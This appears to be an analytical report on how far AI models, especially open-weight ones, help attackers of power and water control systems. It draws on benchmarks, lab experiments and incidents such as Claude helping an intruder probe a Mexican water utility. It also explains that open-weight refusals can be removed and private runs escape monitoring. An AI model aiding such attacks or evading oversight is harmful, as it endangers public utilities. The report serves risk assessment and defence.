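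Plants also have devices that keep a wrong command from doing damage. In a power network, a protective relay trips a circuit breaker when it senses an electrical fault. A motor may have a local setting that blocks remote starts. An attacker who wants to break equipment usually has to get past these devices too, but one who only wants to interrupt service may benefit from them, because an automatic shutdown also stops the water or power.

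Models often get through simulated office networks by trying things until something works. This approach is riskier against industrial control systems, because a wrong guess can make sensitive equipment fail and end the attack.

These differences matter less at badly protected plants. Control networks contain ordinary computers as well as PLCs, and some controllers accept commands from anyone who connects with the right software. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes how a group that US agencies believe is affiliated with Iran reached exposed controllers using the manufacturer's configuration software, without needing an exploit. An attacker in that position can skip the difficult software work but must still know which commands to send.

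### AISI's simulated industrial network

AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", has an attack path of seven steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this range and on "The Last Ones". The newest models were the first to complete any of the industrial steps reliably. They averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and the best run completed three.

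Across the study, performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, so each tenfold increase produced roughly the same improvement, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. Going from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, though the gain on the industrial range may have been smaller. An attacker would need money to use more tokens, but no particular skill. Even a 59% gain would raise an average of 1.4 steps to only about 2.2.

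In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failure was weak evidence about its industrial skills. The earlier scores are open to the same doubt, because a model that completed one step out of seven may never have reached the industrial equipment.

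A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With only ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, but completing the range at all was a large jump from the best result among models released up to February, which was three steps. A model has to get through both the IT and the industrial steps to finish, so these successes are stronger evidence that a model can attack industrial systems than the earlier failures were that models couldn't. Like "The Last Ones", though, Cooling Tower had no active defenders.

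AISI has published no score for an open-weight model on Cooling Tower. In its July comparison, it named only some of the ranges on which it had tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. If Cooling Tower was among the unnamed ones and the results followed the same pattern as on the rest, GLM-5.2 probably completed a step or two at most. Kimi K3 once finished "The Last Ones", so it might get further, but that is a guess.

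### Digital substations

CritBench gives a more direct measurement of open-weight models. Keppler and his colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built its 81 tasks around digital substations, the points in a power grid where networked devices monitor the equipment and switch circuits on and off. In 30 tasks, the model reads configuration files, for example to work out which relays protect which part of the substation. Another 30 use recordings of network traffic. In the remaining 21, the model interacts with a live device and may have to open a circuit breaker or change the threshold at which a relay reacts to a fault.

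In the live tasks, the scoring program checks the device's internal state, so a model can't pass just by reporting that it has opened the breaker.

The tests covered three closed OpenAI models and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5. They compared performance with and without CritLayer, a set of tools that reduces each protocol to simple functions such as reading a value or sending a command. Without CritLayer, the models worked almost entirely through a general-purpose command line.

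| Model | Configuration files, general tools | Recorded traffic, general tools | Live devices, general tools | Live devices, purpose-built tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (closed) | 95.7% | 85.0% | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini (closed) | 78.3% | 76.7% | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano (closed) | 46.7% | 23.3% | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 80.5% | 90.0% | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (open-weight) | 86.4% | 75.0% | 31.2% | 82.6% |

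With general tools, the two open-weight models were good at reading files and traffic but did worse on live devices than GPT-5 nano, the weakest model overall. With CritLayer, they overtook GPT-5 mini, and Qwen3.5's gap with GPT-5.1 shrank from about 35 percentage points to 16. This suggests that the open-weight models already knew a fair amount about substations, and that much of their trouble was in formatting messages correctly and interpreting the replies.

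An attacker can fix a lack of specialized tools more easily than a lack of knowledge. Someone who understands the protocols has to write the tools only once and can then share them with people who don't. A low score for an open-weight model with general tools may therefore understate what it can do for a group that includes an industrial engineer.

Models made mistakes such as trying to change read-only values on a device. The open-weight models often repeated the same actions when a tool failed silently or returned something unfamiliar, and they lost track when they had to recognise one device from its traffic on two networks. The median run used 57,400 tokens for MiniMax M2.5, 45,200 for Qwen3.5 and 17,400 for GPT-5.1. Qwen3.5 still cost about the same as GPT-5.1, at around three cents a run.

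Keppler and colleagues write that models did badly on the tasks with the most serious effects, such as disabling a protection function or faking a measurement. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's average of 98.1% over 21 tasks, which leaves almost no room for repeated failures. Their description must apply mainly to the other models, or to runs without the special tools.

CritBench also makes the attacker's job easier than it would be at a real substation. The model is given the device's address and an objective, and it doesn't have to break into the network. Real relays run their manufacturers' own software and may behave differently from the simulated devices used here. "Opening a breaker" only changes a value in a program. The researchers plan to add real hardware to capture some of what is missing. All five models are older than GLM-5.2, so the results don't show how well the best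 open-weight models of late 2026 would do.

### Planning an attack from supplied information

The Frenos study of October 2026 tested whether models could work out how to attack an industrial system, but did not ask them to carry out the attack. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* lists six frontier models, two American open-weight models and two foreign ones in the study. Frenos ran 16,980 tests, which Yeni Şafak breaks down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 runs in a simulator.

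For each plan, the researchers told the model about the target, the access the attacker already had, the actions available and the goal. The model had to put the actions in an order that would work, and the researchers checked in a simulation whether the plan achieved the goal. A model could therefore score 100% without being able to find a target, gain access or carry out any step of its plan.

The three best models, all from the frontier group, succeeded in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts. The other three frontier models succeeded in 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2%, higher than those three. The best American open-weight model scored 5.2%. With an average of 252 attempts per model, chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

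Refusals might have lowered some of the scores. If a model declined to plan an attack and Frenos counted that as a failure, its score would partly measure its willingness to help. Neither Key4biz nor Sabin mentions refusals, so it isn't clear whether this happened. Yeni Şafak links the gap between commercial and open-weight models to differences in safeguards, but the figures don't support this. Stronger safeguards should lower a model's planning score, yet the three highest-scoring models were commercial.

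The question matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove their refusals. If refusals lowered the 36.2% and 5.2% scores, a modified version of the same model could score higher. But refusals barely interfered with AISI's tests of open-weight models on other hacking tasks, so they may not have mattered much here either.

Better supporting software might also raise the scores, as CritBench's special tools did, but Frenos didn't measure the effect on planning.

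Frenos distinguished the share of attack paths on which a model succeeded at least once from the share of all attempts that succeeded. A model with a low success rate can still be useful to someone who asks for several plans and can tell which one will work. Key4biz reports that some plans left out necessary steps or assumed privileges the attacker didn't have, and notes that a competent person could catch such errors. A beginner probably couldn't, so the model that scored 36.2% may offer more to an experienced team than to the unskilled attackers who worry many people.

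Frenos sells OT security and stands to gain if utilities are worried. It also withheld the names of the models, so nobody else can repeat the tests or check whether its best open-weight model was the newest available. Sabin concludes that freely available models will eventually make such attacks easier. That forecast is reasonable given how quickly open-weight models have followed closed ones elsewhere, but Key4biz is right that the study doesn't show that open-weight models will match the leading models, or when.

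### A real controller and a robotic arm

Two other experiments used real industrial equipment. In the first, the security company Forescout asked Claude to adapt an exploit from one PLC to a similar model from the same manufacturer. Jones (2026) reported the results in early September in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*.

Forescout gave Claude a working exploit for the other PLC, a copy of the new target's software and a physical device to test on. The experiment therefore tested Claude's ability to adapt a known attack rather than discover a new one.

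Claude eventually got the researchers' code running on the new PLC without a password, but it needed extensive help from an expert, who steered it away from false leads and supplied analysis of the device's software. The final stage took eight and a half hours of work over several days and cost $535.74. Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. The model may therefore have given this expert no uplift, and a beginner couldn't have given Claude the help it needed.

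Once the exploit worked, Claude progressed much faster and produced two working variations in 12 minutes. The researchers then tried to turn their access into lasting remote control of the PLC. During this attempt, a program Claude had written permanently disabled the device.

That would not have given an attacker control of the PLC, but it would have been enough for one who only wanted to disable it. In a real plant, the consequences would depend on what the PLC controlled, whether the utility had a spare and whether staff could operate the equipment by hand. The accident also suggests that an attacker who relies on a model without understanding the equipment could do more damage than intended.

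Forescout did the successful part of the work with Opus 4.6, which open-weight models have since matched or beaten on some general hacking tests. An open-weight model might therefore be able to make a similar adaptation with the same amount of expert help. But low-level work on industrial devices differs from most of what those tests measure, so only repeating the experiment with an open-weight model would show whether one can.

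The consulting company Booz Allen went much further in a test reported in October. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that stood in for a manufacturing plant. The laboratory had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. The operators told the models which ranges of network addresses to work in but gave them no engineering documents or guidance on OT. The models achieved all eight attack objectives that Booz Allen had set. In the last test, they found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it. A human had to approve every action before it had a physical effect.

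In one run, a model began acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer network. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked a remote motor start. In another test, a model changed the wrong version of an operator's display, detected that the change had no effect and corrected the mistake. It also found a single gateway computer with live connections to fourteen industrial devices, and identified it as a way to send them commands while showing operators false information. At a waterworks, false information on the screens could delay staff in switching to manual control.

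Booz Allen's results differ from Forescout's partly because the models used different methods of attack. Booz Allen's models wrote some exploits but mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. Forescout gave Claude the harder job of attacking the controller's internal software, and acknowledges that attackers usually have easier options. The models' advantage in Booz Allen's test was speed, because one run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

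Booz Allen itself chose the objectives and built the plant, and Help Net Security gives no success rates, so the models' reliability is hard to judge. The test is still strong evidence that frontier models can now operate some real industrial equipment. It did not measure open-weight models, which would have to catch up with frontier models before an attacker could expect the same results from them.

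### From a plan to physical damage

None of these experiments tested whether a model could deliberately damage an industrial process. In August, Help Net Security drew on work by the security company Kaspersky to argue that a lack of know-how stops attackers from wrecking plants. Attackers can already reach many controllers without an exploit, yet lasting physical damage is rare. The obstacle may well be a lack of knowledge about the process, because every plant is different and much of the necessary information exists only in engineering drawings and employees' memories.

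Other explanations fit the same pattern. Some intruders may not want to cause damage, others may fear retaliation, and safety devices may stop the rest. Forescout's earlier research supports the argument more directly. Its researchers had expert knowledge of controllers, but still needed substantial effort to develop a scenario in which an attacker could override the safety system of a movable bridge.

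AI could make process knowledge easier to acquire. In the failed attempt on the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, attackers used Claude to analyse manuals for the control software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. Attackers can also steal the information from the plant itself. The group that US agencies link to Iran extracted project files from controllers, and TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that the industrial security firm Dragos warns intruders are moving beyond reconnaissance. A model that can read such material quickly would do some of the work for which attackers would otherwise need an engineer.

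Booz Allen's test supports the same conclusion. One model used a protective relay's network traffic, without any documents, to identify the relay as critical to safety. But recognising a relay is much easier than predicting what will happen to a plant if the relay fails.

Industrial companies are asking public AI models about their OT problems, and Kaspersky thinks the knowledge that accumulates there could eventually help attackers. This would depend on developers training new models on those conversations. The risk is lower when a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because the developer never sees the questions.

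The need for process knowledge also protects against some kinds of harm better than others. An attacker needs a lot of this knowledge to destroy a large pump, or to change the chemistry of a town's water without triggering an alarm, but much less to switch equipment off or disable its controllers. Even if the knowledge remains scarce, attackers may be able to cause outages well before they can cause lasting damage.

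Some of the abilities that researchers have measured are closer to causing such harm than others. A successful plan in the Frenos study is still far from it, because every step would have to work on real equipment. The best open-weight model often failed even at the planning.

Adapting an exploit brings an attacker closer to attacking critical infrastructure because it can let them control or destroy an actual device. In Forescout's experiment, though, nothing else depended on the PLC that Claude disabled.

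Of these abilities, controlling equipment is the closest to physical damage. In Booz Allen's laboratory, the arm moved, and the test's rules required human approval. An attacker would not be bound by that rule, but would still have to choose a harmful movement and get past any safety device meant to prevent it. The same applies to a power grid, where opening one breaker may have little effect because operators plan for the loss of individual components. In these tests, open-weight models came closest to physical damage in CritBench, where the two models scored about 82% on live tasks. They used tools that experts had built for them, on simulated devices with no power grid attached.

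## Recorded attacks and what they show about AI's part

Tests show what a model can do when researchers set it a task, but not what attackers do with models. Attackers have disrupted power and water systems for more than a decade, mostly with methods that need no AI. In one well-documented case from January 2026, Claude pointed an intruder towards a water utility's control system, and in August US agencies warned about AI-written scripts aimed at industrial controllers. Investigators named no open-weight model in either case, but this is weak evidence about how much attackers use such models, because running one privately leaves few traces.

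### Attacks that needed no AI

Russia began a series of cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grids in 2015 that left residents without electricity, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Language models couldn't write useful attack code until years later, so a skilled state team could cause a blackout without them.

American water utilities have mostly faced cruder attacks. In November 2023 a group known as CyberAv3ngers began breaking into controllers made by Unitronics. At a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the intruders made the equipment display anti-Israel messages. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, links the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and reports at least 75 compromised devices. The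 attackers replaced the programs on those devices with their own. The tank overflow at Muleshoe followed in January 2024.

The Iran-linked intrusions that began by March 2026 went further, again without using an exploit. Working from rented servers abroad, the group copied project files, which contain the instructions a controller follows, and then altered or deleted parts of them. At one American site, it loaded a file that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Some of the changes also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so the plant could have entered a dangerous state without the operators knowing. A few victims had their operations disrupted and lost money. In their technical account, the agencies don't attribute any step to AI.

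Someone in that group evidently knew the process well enough to tell which instructions mattered, and stolen project files would have helped. Attackers therefore had ways to overcome the shortage of process knowledge that protects many plants, even before they had capable models.

Two attacks on Israeli targets show how much that knowledge matters. At a food plant, an intruder set refrigeration valves to manual and fixed them open, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. Help Net Security reported that engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The incident response company Profero attributed the attack to an Iranian state-directed group. The malware ZionSiphon, written to sabotage Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, deleted itself because of a mistake in the code that checked whether it had reached the right target. Its developers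 had finished the code for spreading by USB stick but not the code for opening a valve. A coding model could probably have caught the mistake, and a model with some knowledge of industrial protocols might have helped with the unfinished code.

Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells hardware for protecting industrial networks, publishes a yearly count of cyberattacks with physical consequences. Its *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) lists 57 such attacks in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The count includes only deliberate, publicly reported attacks with consequences such as a production stoppage, equipment damage or injury. Seven of the 57 hit oil and gas, water, electricity, or metals and mining, and another 14 hit transport. States and politically motivated hackers were responsible for 14 of the 57, twice as many as the year before. Most of the rest were probably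 ransomware.

The count is an imperfect measure of attacks on critical infrastructure because it includes factories and leaves out hospitals and telephone networks. It also leaves out near misses, such as the Russian attack of December 2025 on more than 30 small Polish wind and solar sites, which wiped control devices but did not cut the power. Ginter and colleagues think their total is too low because many victims never disclose what happened.

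Their definition includes attacks that touched only office computers, as long as they disrupted physical operations. They estimate that in earlier years only about 30% of cases involved direct interference with industrial equipment. In the other cases, companies shut down as a precaution, depended on an office system that had failed, or lost a supplier or customer. An apparent ransomware attack closed Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for over a month in 2025, at an estimated cost to the economy of $2.5 billion. The cost alone exceeds the billion-dollar mark that Casper and his co-authors use for a major AI-enabled attack. A model that can't get into the control network could therefore still help someone stop production.

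Where a controller accepts commands from anyone on the internet, an attacker already has a good chance of success, so even an excellent model can add little marginal risk to any single attempt. A model could add more where the attacker lacks something, such as the knowledge to damage a particular process, the persistence to get through a defended network, or the time to attack hundreds of towns. The crude attacks of the past are little guide to how much models would help in those cases. Ginter and colleagues point out that even state teams use the cheapest method that will work, so their past attacks don't show the most they could do.

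A yearly total is also a poor way to detect an AI effect, so investigators have to examine individual cases. If attacks occur independently, a count of 57 varies by seven or eight from chance alone. Five additional attacks made possible by open-weight models would be indistinguishable from that variation, and even the fall from 76 to 57 is not far outside what chance could produce.

### Claude and GPT at the Monterrey water utility

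The best-documented case is from Mexico, where an unidentified attacker broke into several government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 and stole large amounts of data. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to examine the part about the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of those items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

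The attacker had Claude plan the intrusion and write, test and repair the tools. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and produced structured reports in Spanish. The largest tool Claude wrote was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for exploring the network, collecting passwords and moving between machines. The methods came from public sources, but Claude kept revising the program as parts of it failed. In two days it also turned a basic system for controlling compromised machines into one good enough for sustained use. Dragos estimates that such work would traditionally have taken days or weeks.

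The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the control systems and the office network and gives staff a web page for monitoring and control. Although nobody had told Claude anything about industrial systems, within hours of gaining access to the network it had identified the gateway, judged it an important target and found that a single password protected the login page.

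Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems by any other route. The attacker's AI tools had already got through much of the office network before one adequate password stopped the attacker. Help Net Security attributes the failure to decent password practice at the utility.

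The two accounts place different emphasis on who made the decisions. Dragos says Claude identified and investigated the gateway independently, while Help Net Security reports that the attacker was looking for data to steal until the gateway came up, and that Claude tried the passwords after being told to attack. Both accounts can be true if Claude suggested the target and a person approved the attempt. In that case, Claude drew the attacker's attention to a target he might have ignored, but did not choose on its own to attack infrastructure.

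Claude seems to have supplied knowledge that the attacker lacked, since Dragos saw no evidence that the person knew much about industrial systems. A search for the name on the login page might have produced the same information, but only if the attacker had thought to look. Nobody knows how far the same person would have got without AI, and Dragos based its statements about time saved on its experience of other intrusions, not on a controlled comparison.

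Dragos concluded that the models provided no new capability specific to industrial systems, and that it had not seen AI disrupt infrastructure by itself in real attacks. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so its restraint about AI is more credible than its advice that utilities need more monitoring. Infosecurity Magazine dates the findings to 6 May 2026, and they cover one intrusion that used the previous winter's models. Five months later, Booz Allen reported that frontier models had operated real industrial equipment in its laboratory.

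Claude's work at Monterrey did not obviously require a closed model. By June, GLM-5.2 matched the leading closed models of February on AISI's short hacking tasks, and older open-weight models could read substation files well in CritBench. An attacker running an open model on a private server could probably have got similar help a few months later, though GLM-5.2 tends to stall in long operations, which might have slowed the office intrusion.

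### The utility attacks of summer 2026

The attack on Braham's waterworks was part of a wave that reached well beyond Minnesota. Officials in Clayton County, near Atlanta, told residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed, and NPR also reported outages in New Jersey and Michigan. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told NPR that he could not remember attacks affecting operations at so many targets at once. He also knew of victims outside the water sector. CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 water systems in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*.

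The FBI and EPA described the method on 30 July in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The intruders reached two older series of Rockwell controllers over the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, so staff could no longer monitor or command them. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, which is why towns issue boil-water notices. The damage depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on how easily staff could switch to manual operation. The agencies did not name the states, so it is unclear from their notice whether Texas was among them.

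Locking a utility out of its own controller takes much less skill than altering its safety logic, though at least one organisation found changes to its controllers' programs at several sites. The FBI and EPA also suggested that contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which would let an attacker repeat one success elsewhere. An executive at the technology company Everpure gave a simpler explanation in MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*, saying that exposed controllers and default passwords may have been enough. His explanation fits the method in the FBI and EPA notice, though he was not describing an investigation. CISA (2026) described the same lockouts in its own warning that day.

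The FBI and EPA didn't mention AI. The claim that AI played a part comes mainly from a separate warning three weeks later, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). In it, the agencies state as fact that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. The scripts used a freely available software library, imitated ordinary monitoring tools, and could read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies tied no outage to the scripts and believed that the attackers were mainly studying targets and improving their methods to prepare for later disruption.

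The five agencies probably have some basis for saying that AI wrote the scripts, and they have access to intelligence that private researchers lack. But in the main text of the advisory they don't name the attackers or a model, and they don't explain how they know that AI was used. They may have recovered prompts or judged from the style of the code. They also claim that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time required, which is plausible, but they give no measurement. The Iran-linked group had already obtained similar access to controllers with the manufacturers' own software. The scripts may have added only disguise and the ability to make new versions quickly.

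Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, connected the two warnings, writing that the script targeted a device that had played a key role in the water attacks. That is true only if "device" means PLCs in general, because the August warning concerned Siemens equipment, while the FBI had seen the July lockouts only on Rockwell equipment. One group could still be behind both, since the Iran-linked group had targeted Rockwell controllers and also Siemens ones, including a Siemens series that appears in the August warning. If investigators confirmed that connection, the scripts would look like the next stage of an existing campaign, but that wouldn't show that AI had helped to shut down Braham's pump.

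Responsibility for the July attacks was uncertain. Iran was the main suspect, and an unnamed expert told NPR that intelligence linked the activity to the Revolutionary Guard. But neither the US government nor Minnesota had publicly named a culprit when NPR and MeriTalk reported on the attacks.

Sabin also described a case, reported by the Telegraph, in which Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant and caused a four-day shutdown. The wider power supply was unaffected. An expert at the security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents, but he noted that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. Sabin quoted several specialists who said that AI makes such attacks easier, but they were speaking generally, and none presented evidence that anyone had used AI against the plant.

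The evidence of AI's role is therefore strong for Monterrey and moderate for the Siemens scripts. Nobody has published evidence that AI played a role in the July outages or the British shutdown.

### What silence about open-weight models means

Hammer found no proven case of an attacker running an open-weight model privately. Investigators at Monterrey named Claude and GPT, and the agencies behind the Siemens warning named no model. This record may reflect a preference for closed models, since the best of them are more capable and a subscription is simpler than a rack of graphics processors. But the record would look the same if attackers used both kinds equally and investigators could usually identify only the closed ones.

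The developer of a closed model can compare a reported attack with the requests in its customers' accounts, but the developer has no such record when someone runs a model privately. Victims see only what reaches their network, such as a login attempt or a script, and these look much the same whichever model produced them.

Investigators can sometimes tell from code that a model probably wrote it. Help Net Security lists three such cases from the second quarter of 2026, all involving attackers who target industry or defence. In one, researchers identified AI-generated programs for delivering malware. In another, they found code with features typical of language models, and in the third they judged AI assistance likely. Investigators rarely identify which model was responsible. Rewriting the code or asking a model to imitate someone's style can hide its origin, and a programmer who learned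 from AI-written examples may produce similar code without a model.

Incident reports also leave out details unrelated to AI. Ginter and colleagues found that 65% of public incident reports in 2025 did not explain how the attack had affected physical operations. A company that won't disclose how an intruder stopped its production line is unlikely to disclose which AI model the intruder used to write the tools, even if it knows.

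A lack of reported cases can be weak evidence that attackers aren't using open-weight models, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose that attackers use privately run open-weight models in an average of five infrastructure attacks a year, and that investigators have a 10% chance of correctly attributing each one. If the attacks are independent, the expected number of attributed cases is 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 a year. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, then gives a probability of e^(−0.5), or about 61%, that a year passes with no attributed cases. Over two years, the probability is about 37%.

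The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Attacks per year using privately run open-weight models | 2% chance of attribution | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 61% | 22% |
| 20 | 67% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

Each percentage is the chance of no attributed case in a year. If each attack has a 10% chance of being attributed, a year with no attributed case makes 50 attacks very unlikely but is compatible with five. Someone who began the year thinking zero and five attacks equally likely should end it only 62% confident in zero, so in this example the absence of attributed cases is weak evidence that there were no attacks.

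Closed models could dominate the record for the same reason. If investigators identified 60% of attacks that used a closed model and 10% of those that used a private open-weight one, five attacks of each kind would produce an average of 3 reports about closed models and 0.5 about open-weight ones. A reader who took the reports at face value would think that attackers used closed models six times as often.

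The assumption that attacks are independent may not hold. In July one group may have attacked a hundred utilities with the same method, in which case a single recovered server could expose all the attacks. It therefore makes more sense to count campaigns than victims when estimating how many chances there were to discover a model's use. That leaves fewer chances, so a year without a discovery is even less informative.

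For severe attacks, however, a lack of reported AI use should be stronger evidence that there was none. A cyberattack that killed people or blacked out a city would bring in intelligence agencies and police from several countries, and they would keep investigating for years. The chance of attribution might be far above 10%. An open-weight model is unlikely to have already enabled a catastrophe that nobody noticed, although investigators might still miss the model's role in one. The uncertainty is greatest for small disruptions and failed attempts, where one would expect a new tool to be used first.

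Reports can also overstate AI's part in an attack. Security companies gain customers when people fear AI, and an attack that involved a model makes a more interesting story than one that relied on a default password. As attackers come to use AI for ordinary programming, investigators will find signs of it in more cases, including many in which it made no difference to the outcome. To show that a model contributed, investigators would have to establish which step it performed and whether the attacker could have managed without it.

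### How investigators could do better

The Monterrey evidence came from materials the attacker had left behind, not from Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring. Similar materials could reveal the use of an open-weight model, since a seized or abandoned server might hold the prompts, session records or the model itself. Published weights are large files with known contents, so an investigator could match an exact copy to the original release. A modified version would be harder to match but would usually keep the original's structure. Police and security companies would have to know to look for such files and save them before a hosting company wipes a rented machine.

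Victims could also preserve more evidence. In July the FBI and EPA asked utilities reporting an outage for details of their controllers and any unusual network addresses, but did not specifically ask for copies of scripts the intruder had left. They could easily add that request, though a small waterworks that restores its systems in two hours may erase the evidence in the process. In attacks like those in July, where the intruder only had to change a password, there may be no script to save.

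Agencies could also publish more exact notices. They might call code "AI-generated" because investigators read the attacker's prompts, or because an analyst thought the comments in the code looked machine-written. A useful notice would give the basis for the claim, the agencies' confidence in it, and, separately, whether they know which model was used and where it ran. Some of this may have to remain secret to protect sources. Even so, saying that they had identified the model but could not name it would be more informative than the August warning.

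Closed developers could help by searching their records for scripts that investigators recover. A match would show which model the attacker used. If several large developers searched and found nothing, it would become more likely that the attacker used an open-weight model, though they might instead have used a smaller company's closed model or split the work among accounts. Companies that host open-weight models could run the same search if they keep the necessary records, which would leave only use on private machines unchecked.

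Nobody knows the real chance of attribution, and the 10% in the example could be far too high or too low. Researchers could measure it by staging attacks on test networks, some with known closed models, some with known open-weight models and some without AI. They would give the traces to investigators who did not know how each attack was carried out, then count how often the investigators named the right model and how often they blamed AI for an attack that used none. With those two rates, researchers could estimate how many attacks had gone unattributed in a year without reports.

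## What safeguards survive when a model is downloaded or hosted

Whether investigators can trace an attack to an open-weight model depends largely on whose machine ran the model. Attackers who run a downloaded copy themselves escape a host's monitoring and bans, so the only remaining safeguards are the model's trained refusals and any gaps its developer left in its knowledge of hacking. Current open-weight models refuse little hacking work, and users can remove the refusals. Gaps in knowledge are harder to fill, but Moonshot's recent attempt to create them seems to have had a modest effect.

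### Private machines, rented servers and hosted services

Suppose three groups want to use Kimi K3 against a waterworks like Braham's. One buys its own machines, another rents servers from a cloud company, and a third opens an account with a company that runs the model and sells access to it. All three use the same weights, but outsiders have very different powers over each group.

| | Own machines | Rented servers | Hosted service |
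|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the requests? | Only the group | Normally only the group | The host |
| What can refuse them? | The model's training, if the group leaves its refusals in place | The model's training, on the same condition | The model's training and the host's filters |
| Who can identify the group? | Nobody, without finding the machines | The cloud company, from account and payment details | The host, from account and payment details |
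| Who can cut off access? | Nobody | The cloud company, until the group rents elsewhere | The host, until the group moves elsewhere |

With a hosted service, every request and answer passes through the host's software, so the host can filter them whatever the model itself would do. A company that rents out servers supplies only the machine. It knows who pays and roughly how much data comes and goes, but it doesn't normally read what its customers process. When people run a model on their own machines, no outsider handles the requests or answers.

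A developer cannot monitor a model that others download and run themselves. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face, running them on its own cloud servers and asking the model to write exploits. None of the requests went through Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not see or block them.

Even bans are less effective for open-weight models. Someone Anthropic bans from Claude has to get around the ban to use Claude again, but someone banned by one host of Kimi K3 can switch hosts or download the model.

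Developers can keep some influence over hosts through the licence. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and take in more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot could use those agreements to require monitoring, though the article mentions no such term, and smaller hosts don't have to sign an agreement. Z.ai has less influence over hosts of GLM-5.3 because it released the model under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

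### Hardware and running costs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's description of the model, lists the weights in a four-bit format, or half a byte each, for a total of 1.4 terabytes. An accelerator, the kind of processor that runs large models, may have 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill about ten of them (1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.9). The actual files are slightly bigger; a user's copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* on Hugging Face has 96 parts of about 17 gigabytes each, roughly 1.6 terabytes in all, which would fill twelve accelerators. Running the model takes more memory for the text it is working on.

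Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the machine has to keep all of them in fast memory to answer quickly. A user willing to wait much longer for each answer could store most of them in slower, cheaper memory.

A gaming computer falls far short of what this model needs to run properly. A very good gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill the memory of 44 cards. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reaches much the same conclusion about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size. Individuals who want a model this large have to rent servers or use a host.

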